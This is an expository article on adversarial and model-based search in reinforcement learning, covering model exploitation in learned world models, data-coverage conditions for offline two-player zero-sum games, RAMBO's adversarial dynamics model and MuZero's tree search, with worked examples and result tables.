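# Adversarial search over learned dynamics models: whether it finds strategies the training data lack, and how novelty is judged

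## What it means for a strategy to be absent from the data

Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose sequences of actions that collect reward. Some methods learn by acting in the world and observing the results. Others use recorded experience to build a model that predicts the results of actions, then search for good behaviour inside the model, where a crash does no damage and a thousand attempts may take seconds. Because the model gives a prediction for any action, including actions nobody ever took, the search can find behaviour that appears in no record. That behaviour may also work in the world, in which case the program has found something new, or it may work only in the model because the model's predictions are wrong there. If there is an opponent, behaviour that beats every opponent in the records may still lose to the next one.

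### States, actions and a model fitted from records

In a simple example, a driverless cart moves between the rooms of a warehouse. Its *state* is everything that affects what happens next, which here is just the room it is in. Its *actions* are the doors it can take. A *reward* is a number that follows each move, such as 1 for reaching the loading bay and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the usual formal version, the Markov decision process, which adds a transition rule and a discount factor. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The discount factor, γ, is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the cart got to the room.

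A *policy*, or strategy, is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, in every state. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

In *offline learning*, the program learns from a fixed dataset and cannot collect more data from the environment. The *behaviour policy* is whatever produced the data, in the terminology of *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a widely used collection of such datasets. This policy may be a person, a hand-written controller or a half-trained program, and the learning program is usually not told which.

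A *dynamics model* is a function that predicts the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and action. Researchers train one by ordinary curve-fitting. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) use recorded triples of observation, action and next observation, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the squared distance between its prediction and the record. When the observations are images, an encoder first compresses each one into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and the model predicts the next list. Researchers call this kind of model a *world model*. The training procedure doesn't penalise wrong predictions for states and actions missing from the dataset, but the model still outputs predictions for them.

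A learned dynamics model is mainly used for planning or for training a policy. A planner feeds candidate sequences of actions through the model, using each prediction as the next input, and keeps the sequence with the best predicted outcome. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes Dreamer, a system that trains a policy inside the model. One network predicts what follows from each action, a second (the critic) estimates the return from each predicted state, and a third (the actor) shifts towards actions with higher estimated returns. The actor and critic learn from imagined sequences that begin at recorded states and run for 16 steps. That version of Dreamer also keeps playing in the real environment, so it collects new data that can correct its mistakes, which an offline learner cannot do.

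### Adding a second player

Suppose now that a rival cart tries to block the first. What happens next depends on both carts' actions. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, so that their rewards add up to zero, the game is *zero-sum*, and a single number describes how any two strategies fare against each other. Write V(π, σ) for the first player's expected return when the first plays π and the second plays σ. A pair (π\*, σ\*) is a *Nash equilibrium* if

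V(π, σ\*) ≤ V(π\*, σ\*) ≤ V(π\*, σ) for every π and every σ.

The left-hand inequality means that the first player cannot do better by switching strategies alone, and the right-hand one means that the second player cannot reduce the first player's value by switching alone. So π\* guarantees the first player at least V(π\*, σ\*) against any opponent, including opponents absent from the records.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move with probability one third, which guarantees an average payoff of zero. If every opponent in the dataset plays rock, a learner that treats those opponents as a fixed part of the environment will settle on paper. It will win every simulated round, then lose every real round to an opponent who plays scissors. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes the general point that a learner among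 other players faces a Markov decision process when the others' strategies are fixed, but not when they are learning too.

*Adversarial search* drops the assumption that they hold still. It optimises one side's choices against another side that is trying to make it fail, and so it needs predictions about replies that the recorded players may never have made. (How much data that takes is something a two-by-two game can settle exactly.)

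### Three ways to be missing

"Not in the training data" can mean at least three things, and they put very different demands on the model.

A strategy may be absent from the data because it is a *new combination* of steps that all occur in the dataset, but never in that order in a single run. It may include an *untried action*, one that no run contains in that state, even though many runs visited it. Or it may enter an *unrecorded region*, a set of states that no run reached.

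A new combination is the least demanding kind of novelty. In the basic form Fu and colleagues describe, the data contain a path from A to B and another from B to C, and the learner joins them into a path from A to C. An example with the cart and three recorded runs can be worked through by hand, using numbers.

- The first run starts in room A, goes to B, then to a dead end D. Reward 0.
- The second starts in A and goes to a side exit F. Reward 0.5.
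- The third starts in another room, E, goes to B, then to the loading bay C. Reward 1.

Let γ be 0.9. Planning works backwards from B, where the move to C is worth 1 and the move to D is worth 0, so being in B is worth 1. The move from A to B earns nothing immediately, so its value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while the move from A to F is worth 0.5. The plan from A is therefore to go to B and then to C. No run contains that sequence, and the only recorded cart that went from A to B earned nothing.

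Researchers call this *stitching*, and it depends on handling the data transition by transition. Programs that copy whole runs, even selectively, have trouble with it. For instance, return-conditioned imitation learns which actions went with which returns and is then given a high return as its target. At A, the highest return on record is 0.5, by way of F, so no recorded run shows how to get a higher one from there. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, argue that such methods cannot stitch in general, even with infinite data. For finite data, they construct a four-state problem in which the method needs on the order of 10^(H/2) runs of length H to beat the behaviour policy. At 20 steps that is ten billion runs, whereas working backwards needs only data that cover the individual transitions.

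Some benchmarks are designed to test whether a program can complete a task that no run in its training data completes. In *D4RL*'s simulated kitchen, a robot arm must bring several objects, such as a microwave door and a kettle, into a desired arrangement. *Latent Plan Transformer for Trajectory Abstraction* (2024) notes that the "mixed" recordings for this task contain no complete solution.

The A-to-C plan is plainly new in one sense, since no recorded cart made the whole trip. But Fu and colleagues rightly distinguish stitching recorded trips together from generalising outside the dataset, and every individual prediction in this plan is backed by a record. The plan does rely on the Markov assumption, which here means that B is the same state whichever way the cart reached it. If carts from A arrive with a flat battery and the state leaves out the battery, they can't complete the stitched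 route.

A dataset can cover a situation in great detail and still contain nothing about an action that nobody tried there. If every recorded driver braked at a certain junction, the data don't show what happens when a driver accelerates through it. The model has to extrapolate from other actions at that junction or from similar junctions elsewhere. These gaps are probably common, because many datasets come from people or controllers that do much the same thing each time. Fu and colleagues list such narrow data among the known causes of failure in offline learning.

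In an unrecorded region the model has even less data to base its predictions on, and errors compound because each prediction becomes the input to the next. Agrawal and colleagues give this as one reason why planning goes wrong, since the optimiser drives the model into states that training never included. The categories also overlap in practice, because one untried action is often enough to leave the recorded region. Where states are continuous, no state recurs exactly, so "recorded" has to mean "close to something recorded", which raises the problem of how to measure novelty.

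### A strategy that worked only in the copy

*Model exploitation* means finding a strategy that scores well only because the learned model is wrong. Ordinary random error is enough to cause this. If a thousand candidate strategies are all worth exactly 0, and the model's estimate of each is off by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average about 3.2. With a million candidates, it will average about 4.9. A search that keeps the highest score therefore selects for overestimates, and a more thorough search selects for larger ones.

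The best-known demonstration is *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs and the player must dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and the task counts as solved when the average over 100 consecutive games exceeds 750. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and used them to train two networks. One compressed each frame into 64 numbers. The other learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the player dies, from the current numbers, the action and a running memory. Together, the two networks formed the copy of the game. Ha and Schmidhuber then evolved a very small controller, with 1,088 parameters, to survive as long as possible inside this copy, without showing it the real game.

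In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that, in some runs, kept the monsters in the learned copy of the game from firing a single shot. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that extinguished it. The real game has no rule that lets a player's movement produce either effect.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons. The first is that the copy was only approximate, and its predictions were wrong in the states the controller reached, which were far from anything random play had produced. The second is that the controller could read the copy's running memory, like a player who can see the game engine's internal variables, and so could learn to steer it. Stepping left and stepping right each appeared thousands of times in the data, but the sequence of steps apparently carried the copy into a region the data didn't cover. A strategy that uses only familiar actions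 is therefore not necessarily just a new combination of what the data contain.

Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this problem with randomness. The second network outputs a probability distribution over possible next states, and the copy draws one of them. A setting called *temperature* controls how widely it draws. Near zero, it nearly always picks the most likely state, while higher values let in less likely ones. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game over 100 runs.

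| Temperature | Score in the copy | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperature settings, the controllers were nearly perfect in the copy and no better than random play in the game. This was partly because the monsters in the copy never went from waiting to firing at 0.10, so any behaviour survived without needing to exploit the copy's errors. Raising the temperature brought the fireballs back. It also made it harder to exploit the copy, because a trick that depends on steering it through one particular series of internal states fails when the next state is partly a matter of chance. Dodging still works in a noisy copy, and it also works in the real game. At 1.15 the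 copy was harder than the real game, and the controller did better in the game than in the copy. At 1.30 there was enough noise to interfere with learning.

Scores in the copy fall steadily down the table, so choosing a temperature by them would have produced the worst controller of the five. Only the scores from the real game show that 1.15 was the best setting. Those scores varied widely at 1.15 (± 556), so many individual runs ended early.

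### Whether exploitation can be detected from inside

Doom's monsters are part of the environment and do not adapt, and the copy of the game was learned from random play. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that includes an opponent. It uses a learned model of a battle game in which two teams of five heroes fight over lanes and towers. The policy controlled one team, and its training updates came only from imagined games. Its opponent, in both the model and the real test games, was the program that comes with the game.

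Partway through training, the policy was winning about a third of its real games from one side of the map. Within a few more updates, its real wins fell to nearly nothing, while its reward inside the model kept improving. Kieto found that no quantity measured inside the model had a correlation with real wins stronger than 0.37 in either direction, whereas kills and deaths in real games tracked the collapse closely (0.84 and 0.82). The policy was learning to stop fighting, because the model gave too much reward for gathering experience safely and penalized deaths. The model predicted the right number of tower falls on its original data, but 1.79 times the real number on the policy's own games.

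Kieto fixed the collapse by dropping the penalty for deaths, retraining the model continuously on the policy's latest real games, and keeping the policy close to the version that had done best in real play. The final policy won 70.2% of 600 fresh games from that side. It won none from the other side, though neither does the distributed program when it plays itself from there. The recovery is impressive, but the opponent was frozen throughout, so in Garrido-Merchán's terms the policy solved a one-player problem. The result doesn't show how the policy would do against an opponent that adapts. The method also took about 46,000 real games, most of them to choose between versions of the policy, and an offline learner can't play new games.

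Planners do not always exploit errors in a learned model. Agrawal and colleagues measure exploitation as the real distance from the goal at the end of a plan minus the distance the model predicted. On a maze task, using the same model, this gap was large for a planner that adjusted its actions by following the model's gradients and practically zero for one that sampled many action sequences and kept the best. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, and tentatively attributes this to planning only a short way ahead and replanning at every step.

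Short horizons keep errors from piling up, but they also limit how far a plan can get from the recorded data. *Pessimism*, which means valuing a strategy at the low end of what the data allow, has a similar drawback. It makes strategies that run through uncertain regions look unattractive, including the good ones. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes the same dilemma for systems that filter imagined experience before learning from it. A strict threshold discards useful experience, but loosening it admits states that the model cannot predict.

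Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from machine learning, that the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and exploits. This is almost unavoidable in a learned model, because the search raises predicted reward, which can rise either because a strategy is better or because the model overestimates it. If both kinds of strategy are missing from the data, a high score in the model does not show which is which.

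## A two-by-two game and the data an equilibrium search needs

In Doom and in the battle game, the opposition followed fixed rules. A search needs more data when the opponent can change strategy, and a game with two moves per side can show why. In *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) construct two such games, both zero-sum. In each, a row player chooses a1 or a2 while a column player chooses b1 or b2. The table shows the row player's payoffs.

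| | Game 1: b1 | Game 1: b2 | Game 2: b1 | Game 2: b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a2 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

The games differ only in what happens when a2 meets b1.

In Game 1, the column player, who wants the row player's payoff to be low, chooses b1 because it gives a lower payoff than b2 in both rows (0.25 against 0.5, and 0 against 0.75). The row player's best response is a1, which gives 0.25 rather than 0, so the equilibrium is (a1, b1), with a value of 0.25. In Game 2, the row player chooses a2 because it gives a higher payoff than a1 in both columns. The column player responds with b2, which gives 0.75 rather than 1, so the equilibrium is (a2, b2), with a value of 0.75.

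Suppose a dataset holds a million rounds, a third each of (a1, b1), (a1, b2) and (a2, b2), and none of (a2, b1). Either game could have produced these rounds, so a program cannot determine from them which game was played, even with another million rounds of the same kind. A single round of (a2, b1) would identify the game, because the payoffs are fixed numbers.

In the data, the row player has often played a2 and the column player has often played b1, but never in the same round. The outcome depends on both moves, so for a dynamics model a new pair of familiar moves is an untried action.

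### The best that any program can do

The usual measure of distance from equilibrium is the *duality gap*, which is zero at an equilibrium. It is the most the row player could get against the column player's strategy, minus the least the row player's own strategy could get against any reply.

Let p be the probability that the row player chooses a1, and q the probability that the column player chooses b1. In Game 1 the row player's strategy guarantees only 0.25p, because the column player can reply with b1. The row player can earn 0.5 − 0.25q by playing a1 against the column player's mix, so the gap is at least 0.5 − 0.25p − 0.25q. In Game 2 the column player can hold the row player to 0.75 − 0.25p by choosing b2. The row player can earn 0.75 + 0.25q by playing a2 against the column player's mix, so the gap is at least 0.25p + 0.25q. These two lower bounds add up to 0.5 for any p and q, so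 at least one of the gaps must be 0.25 or more.

Mixing half and half reaches that limit. In Game 1 the perfect reply earns 0.375 and the guarantee is 0.125. In Game 2 they are 0.875 and 0.625, so the gap is 0.25 in both games. A program that chooses (a1, b1) instead has a gap of 0 in Game 1 and 0.75 in Game 2.

### Three levels of coverage

Cui and Du study Markov games of H steps, in which both players see the state and the next state depends on both their actions. An equilibrium pair of strategies is written (μ\*, ν\*). The data *cover* a pair of strategies if every situation the pair can reach (a state and two actions, at a given step) has some chance of appearing in the data. Cui and Du compare three conditions. The counts in the last two columns are for a one-step game whose equilibrium uses a single move per player.

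| Condition | What the data must cover | Pairs needed, 2 moves each | Pairs needed, 100 moves each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-strategy concentration | (μ\*, ν\*) | 1 | 1 |
| Unilateral concentration | (μ\*, ν) for every ν, and (μ, ν\*) for every μ | 3 | 199 |
| Uniform concentration | Every pair of actions in every state, at every step | 4 | 10,000 |

With one player, the data only need to cover the best strategy, since a program can put a low value on everything else. With two players, a program has to rule out profitable deviations to establish that a pair is an equilibrium. The million rounds above include the equilibrium pair of both games, so they satisfy single-strategy concentration in both. They still don't identify the equilibrium, because they lack one of the pairs that unilateral concentration requires.

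When the equilibrium mixes all the moves, as in rock-paper-scissors, the unilateral condition requires the same coverage as the uniform one. Each player's deviations can meet any of the other player's moves, so the data must include all nine pairs.

Cui and Du prove that unilateral concentration is both sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. If a dataset may miss even one deviation, then for every algorithm there is some game on which the gap stays at 0.25 or more, however large the dataset. The same two games also prove this when the players move in turn. Some games need less data. For example, if a1 had the highest possible payoff against both columns, the dataset would not need to include a2. Later theory has still kept the condition, and *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) adapts it to games in which players also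 hold private information.

### Pessimism, step by step

Cui and Du prove sufficiency with an algorithm that applies pessimism to both players. In its simpler version it works as follows.

1. Count how often each state and pair of actions occurs at each step. The frequencies of what came next are the dynamics model. Where there are no records, set the reward to 0 and treat all next states as equally likely.
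2. Give each entry a penalty of 4√(H²ι/m), where m is its count (or 1, if the count is zero) and ι is a logarithmic term that grows with the size of the game and the confidence required. A hundred times as many records make the penalty ten times smaller.
3. Work backwards from the last step with two tables of values. In the lower table, an entry is the reward plus the predicted future value minus the penalty, with a floor of 0. In the upper table the penalty goes on instead of coming off, with a ceiling at the most that a player could still earn.
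4. In each state, solve each table as a matrix game and pass its equilibrium value back to the step before.
5. Give the row player the strategy from the lower table and the column player the strategy from the upper table.

Each player thus plans for the least favourable payoffs consistent with the data. In the two-by-two example with plenty of rounds, the penalties on the three recorded pairs shrink towards zero, while the missing pair is worth 0 in the lower table and 1 in the upper one. The lower table is then Game 1 and the upper table is Game 2, so the row player chooses a1 and the column player chooses b2. In both games, a1 guarantees the row player at least 0.25 and b2 limits the column player's loss to 0.75. But together the two choices leave a gap of 0.5 in either game, twice that of the half-and-half mix. In Game 2 the row player gives up a2, the better move, because the data contain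 no round of a2 against b1.

With high probability, the algorithm's lower value is below what the row player's strategy guarantees, and its upper value is above the most the column player's strategy can lose. The difference between them is therefore an upper bound on the true gap. In the example, the bound is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, which equals the true gap. This partly answers an objection in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026), which calls unilateral coverage circular because one must know the equilibrium to check whether the data are good enough to find it. The objection holds before the search, but afterwards the two tables show how far off the answer could be, at least in games small enough for counting.

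A refined version, with penalties based on the variance of the predicted values, has a gap of order

√(C\*SABH³/n).

n is the number of recorded games. Because of the square root, halving the gap takes four times as many games. S is the number of states, and A and B are the numbers of moves available to the two players. Data on one table entry don't help estimate the others, so a bigger table needs more data. H is the length of a game, and doubling it multiplies the data needed by eight.

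C\* measures how well the data cover the situations that one-sided deviations from an equilibrium can reach. For each deviation and situation, the relevant ratio is the probability that the deviation reaches the situation divided by the situation's probability in the data. C\* is the largest such ratio, for whichever equilibrium makes it smallest. If a deviation from that equilibrium reaches some situation in half its games and only one recorded game in 200 contains it, C\* is at least 100. If no recorded game can contain it, C\* is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. "Of order" omits constants and logarithmic factors, and the bound applies only when n is at least C\*SABH⁴.

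### Needing less data

Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games*, reduce the factor AB to A + B. With 100 moves per player that means 200 instead of 10,000. Their setting is a game without a fixed end, where 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of H, and the number of recorded transitions needed for a gap of ε is of order

C S(A + B) / ((1 − γ)³ε²).

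C is C\* with the numerator of each ratio capped, so it is never larger than C\*. The method is surprisingly simple, using a frequency table for the dynamics, a variance-based penalty and repeated backward passes. Yan and colleagues also prove that no method can do better by more than a logarithmic factor, so any larger reduction in the data needed would require a different measure of coverage or special structure in the game.

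Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023), in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, use that approach. Their method computes an optimistic and a pessimistic value for each candidate strategy, uses them to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's gap, and keeps the candidate with the smallest bound. The data must cover the equilibrium and the deviation that appears to gain the most under the optimistic values. If the data cover that deviation poorly, the analysis can substitute a better-covered one and add the difference between their apparent gains. This requirement is never stricter than the unilateral one, though in the worst case it is the same. Their example is a three-by-three game.

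| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| a2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| a3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

With the row player maximising, (a1, b1) is the equilibrium. The paper's text reverses the roles, which can't be right, since the column player would then switch to b2. The data contain (a1, b1) with probability p₁ and each of the four one-sided deviations with a much smaller probability p₂. The unilateral analysis requires about 1/(p₂ε²) samples, while Zhang and colleagues' analysis requires only the larger of 1/p₂ and 1/(p₁ε²). For p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, that is 20,000 samples instead of ten million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

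Each deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff by 0.25, a large enough difference for a few rough observations to rule it out. Only the equilibrium payoff needs precise measurement, though p₂ must still be above zero.

### Training the dynamics model as the opponent

Counting doesn't work for continuous states such as a robot's joint angles. A common substitute is to train several networks and penalise predictions on which they disagree, but these uncertainty estimates can be unreliable. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, avoid them by turning the dynamics model into the adversary. The task has only one player, so the opponent exists only during training, and its moves are the model's predictions.

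Formally, the method looks for the policy π with the best value in the worst model from a set M:

max over π of the min over T in M of V(π, T).

M contains every model whose predictions are close, on average over the recorded states and actions, to those of the model that best fits the data. This average doesn't constrain predictions outside the recorded data, so a model in M can predict any outcome there, however bad. A policy that depends on unrecorded states will therefore score badly in at least one model in M.

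In practice the program fits a model to the data in the ordinary way and then alternates between two updates. It first runs the policy inside the model for two or five steps from recorded states, and improves the policy on a mixture of real and imagined transitions. It then adjusts the model to reduce

λ × (the policy's value in the model) − (the average log-probability of the recorded transitions).

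The adversarial term lowers the policy's value by making bad outcomes more likely in the model, while the other term keeps the predictions close to the records. The adversarial term's weight λ is small (0.0003), so the records mostly determine the predictions where records exist. Elsewhere, only the adversarial term applies directly.

The guarantee comes from earlier theory by Uehara and Sun. With high probability, a policy that solves the max-min problem falls short of any comparison policy by at most an amount that is proportional to √C/(1 − γ)² and shrinks as the data grow. C depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy. It is the largest ratio, across candidate models, of squared error along that policy's path to squared error on the data. Also with high probability, the solved policy's value in the worst model is no higher than its value in the real environment. Both results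 assume an exact solution. RAMBO uses neural networks, a hand-set λ and a likelihood term in place of the limit on distance, so the theorem motivates the program but doesn't guarantee its output.

Rigter and colleagues tested it on eighteen D4RL datasets, twelve from simulated walking and running robots and six from a robot in a maze. A score of 0 means random behaviour and 100 means expert behaviour, and the table shows the summed scores.

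| | Twelve locomotion tasks | Six maze tasks |
|---|---|---|
| RAMBO | 826.2 | 67.0 |
| RAMBO, settings chosen offline | 785.5 | 37.8 |
| Same rollout lengths, no adversarial updates | 694.4 | 45.8 |
| Best competing method | 773.0 | 378.0 |
| Copying the data | 300.8 | 120.0 |

The top row isn't strictly offline, because it reports the best of three settings for each dataset after all three were tried in the real simulator. That selection may account for some of the 132-point advantage over the version without an adversary, but probably not all of it, since the settings chosen offline also did much better. For some datasets the best setting was λ = 0, which means no adversary.

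RAMBO was strongest on mediocre data. With recordings of a half-trained two-legged walker, copying scored 6.6 and RAMBO scored 86.9. When the data included expert runs of a one-legged hopper, copying scored 111.9 and RAMBO scored 83.3. All the model-based methods did poorly in the mazes, possibly because their policies are too aggressive and hit the walls. The walker scores show that search in the model can perform far better than copying, but they don't show whether the policy recombined recorded steps or correctly extrapolated beyond them.

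Later papers mostly criticise how RAMBO trains its adversary. In *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026), Qiao, Lyu and colleagues varied λ and found no useful middle setting on a dataset of expert data for a running robot. Values from 0 to 0.005 made no clear difference to the estimated returns, while at 0.05 and 0.1 the estimates fell to very large negative numbers, and at 0.1 training collapsed. Their replacement samples states within a distance ξ of each recorded next state and trains the model to predict a next state about as bad as the worst of them, so ξ controls the pessimism directly. They report significantly better scores than RAMBO's. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2025) also reports unstable training in RAMBO and better results from its own method on twelve tasks.

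Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, object to the alternating updates, in which each side treats the other as fixed. In their version the policy leads and the model follows, so each policy update accounts for how the worst-case model would change in response. They report that their method gets the best results on twelve locomotion tasks with added noise and three simulated tokamak tasks. Without noise, it matches the best method and outperforms RAMBO. They also say that two lemmas in Uehara and Sun's analysis of a similar objective are wrong, and they prove their own bound, which has much the same form and also requires a finite coverage coefficient.

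### How far the guarantees reach

The warehouse cart shows what such a coefficient permits. Suppose the three recorded runs are equally common. The new route from A through B to C uses the door from A to B, which a third of the runs took at the first step, and the door from B to C, which a third took at the second. The largest ratio of the route's visits to the recorded visits is 3, so the one-player guarantees apply to this stitched route with a small coefficient. If the route included a door that no recorded run used, the ratio would be infinite.

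So these theorems support strategies that combine covered steps in new ways. In a game, the data must also cover what opponents could do against the new strategy. The theorems do not support a strategy that enters a region missing from the data, unless a further assumption links that region to the data.

*Beyond Pessimism* (2026) makes such an assumption precise by restricting the possible payoff functions to a class in which any two functions that nearly agree on the data must also nearly agree at the unrecorded point. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) uses the same idea in place of the ratio of visits, in games with many steps. The error ratios in RAMBO's guarantee and in Zhang and colleagues' analysis work similarly. *Beyond Pessimism* also drops the uncertainty penalty. It fits the payoffs by least squares, then solves a game that penalizes straying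 from a reference strategy. It still needs the data to cover one-sided deviations, but it measures that coverage through the class of functions.

In the two-by-two game, such an assumption can determine the missing payoff. Suppose each payoff is the sum of a part that depends on the row and a part that depends on the column. Switching from b2 to b1 lowers the payoff by 0.25 in row a1, so it must do the same in row a2, which makes the payoff at (a2, b1) 0.5. The ratio of visits at that pair is infinite, but under this assumption the squared error there is at most nine times the average squared error on the three recorded pairs. In the completed table, a2 is better for the row player in both columns and b1 is better for the column player in both rows, so the equilibrium is (a2, b1), the only pair that nobody has played.

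If payoffs add up this way, the search has found a correct strategy outside the data. They don't in Cui and Du's two games, where the true payoff is 0 in one and 1 in the other, and playing (a2, b1) leaves a gap of 0.25 in both. The three recorded payoffs fit the additive rule perfectly whichever game produced them, so no test on those records could show that the rule is wrong. Evidence for the rule has to come from elsewhere, such as known physics or a trial of the missing pair.

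## MuZero's tree search over learned rules

In a board game, a program can try a pair of moves missing from its training data and see what happens. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind program that does this over millions of games. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, searched for good moves using a perfect simulator of the rules. MuZero learns a substitute for the simulator from its own games, searches inside it, and then plays the chosen moves in the real game.

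### What the model predicts

The model consists of three functions, all neural networks.

- The *representation function* h turns recent observations into a hidden state: s⁰ = h(observations). In Go the observations are the last eight board positions, and in an Atari video game they are the last 32 screen images and actions.
- The *dynamics function* g takes a hidden state and a candidate action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
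- The *prediction function* f takes a hidden state and gives a probability for each action and an expected return: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

To look several moves ahead, MuZero applies g repeatedly, without ever predicting a board or a screen.

Each training example is a short stretch of a recorded game. MuZero encodes the first position, then applies g to the next five actions that the player really took. It adjusts all three functions together to reduce

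Σₖ [ℓʳ(uₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₖ, pᵏ)] + c‖θ‖².

Each ℓ measures the error in one prediction made k steps ahead. The predicted reward should match the observed reward u. The predicted value should match z, which is the final result in a board game and, in Atari, the next ten rewards plus an estimate of what follows. The predicted action probabilities should match π, the share of a search's visits that each action received at that point in the game. The last term keeps the parameters θ small.

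This loss does not compare the hidden state with the real state, so two screens that differ only in decoration can share a hidden state, because the difference never affects the score. A model is *value-equivalent* for a set of policies if it predicts the right returns for all of them, even if it otherwise barely resembles the environment. To guarantee perfect planning, the set has to include every deterministic policy. MuZero's loss uses only actions that were played, so it gives no such guarantee for other actions.

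### How the search chooses

Before each move, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures with the current position at its root. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation has three stages.

1. *Selection.* Starting at the root, follow the action with the highest score until the path reaches an action that no simulation has tried.
2. *Expansion.* Apply g once to get a new hidden state, and f once to get its value and action probabilities.
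3. *Backup.* Add the new value, and any rewards along the way, to the running average of every action on the path.

The score of action a in state s is

Q(s, a) + P(s, a) × c × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average value of the simulations that took a. N(s, a) is the number of those simulations, and N(s) is the total for all actions in s. P(s, a) is the *policy prior*, the probability f assigned to a. The factor c is 1.25 + log((N(s) + 19,653)/19,652), so it stays close to 1.25 unless the search is very large. After the last simulation, MuZero picks a real move with probabilities based on the visit counts N(s, a).

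In a two-player game the search chooses moves for both sides, each for its own benefit, so this is adversarial search inside a learned model. With correct rules and unlimited simulations, it converges to the equilibrium value of a zero-sum game. With 800 simulations, the result depends heavily on the prior. Suppose one action has a prior of 90% and an average value (Q) of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and has received all 800 visits. Its score is about 0.54. An untried action starts with Q = 0, so its score is about 36.5 times its prior, and the search will try it only if the prior is above about 1.5%. The search would not try an action with a prior of 0.1% until after about 44,000 simulations, however good the action was. In training games, random noise added to the prior at the root can lead the search to try unlikely moves, but only as the next move to play.

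### Results from a moving dataset

MuZero became slightly stronger than AlphaZero in Go and matched it in chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Its median score on 57 Atari games was 2,041%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%. The best earlier program, R2D2, had a median of 1,921%, and MuZero beat it on 42 of the games. A search can hardly plan towards a reward that has never appeared in its data. In Montezuma's Revenge, MuZero scored 0, the same as random play, while human testers averaged 4,753 points.

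MuZero generated the training data for these results by playing, so the dataset kept changing. The latest version of the network plays continually, and in board games the training program keeps the most recent million games. Suppose the search picks a move that no recorded game contains, because the model overrates it. If MuZero plays the move and loses, the game joins the data and later training lowers the estimate, which corrects the search's exploitation of the model's error. If the move wins, MuZero will play it more often. Either way, the strategy is now in the data, so it can be called new only relative to the data at a particular time.

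### Accuracy on unfamiliar actions

MuZero's strength doesn't show how accurate its model is outside its usual play. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examines this in three tasks with no randomness: balancing a pole on a moving cart (Cart Pole), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and the Atari game Breakout. The researchers trained 30 MuZero agents on each of the first two tasks and 20 on Breakout, and saved copies throughout training. They measured a model's error by comparing the total discounted reward a sequence of actions would really earn with the total the model predicted.

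They first tested the most favourable case, the behaviour of the agent that had collected the data. Errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the lengths used in training (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). The models were therefore not fully value-equivalent even for their own agents' policies.

He and his colleagues then ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two tasks, by how likely the agent was to choose it. In all three tasks, the model's error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agents' choices became more predictable and their data less varied.

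Many unlikely sequences are bad play, so a planner loses little by misjudging them. A more informative test used a model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another. Models were most accurate on policies from their own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies, which were the improvements that planning was supposed to find. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because the policies' rewards differ little over five steps.

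### What the prior protects and what it hides

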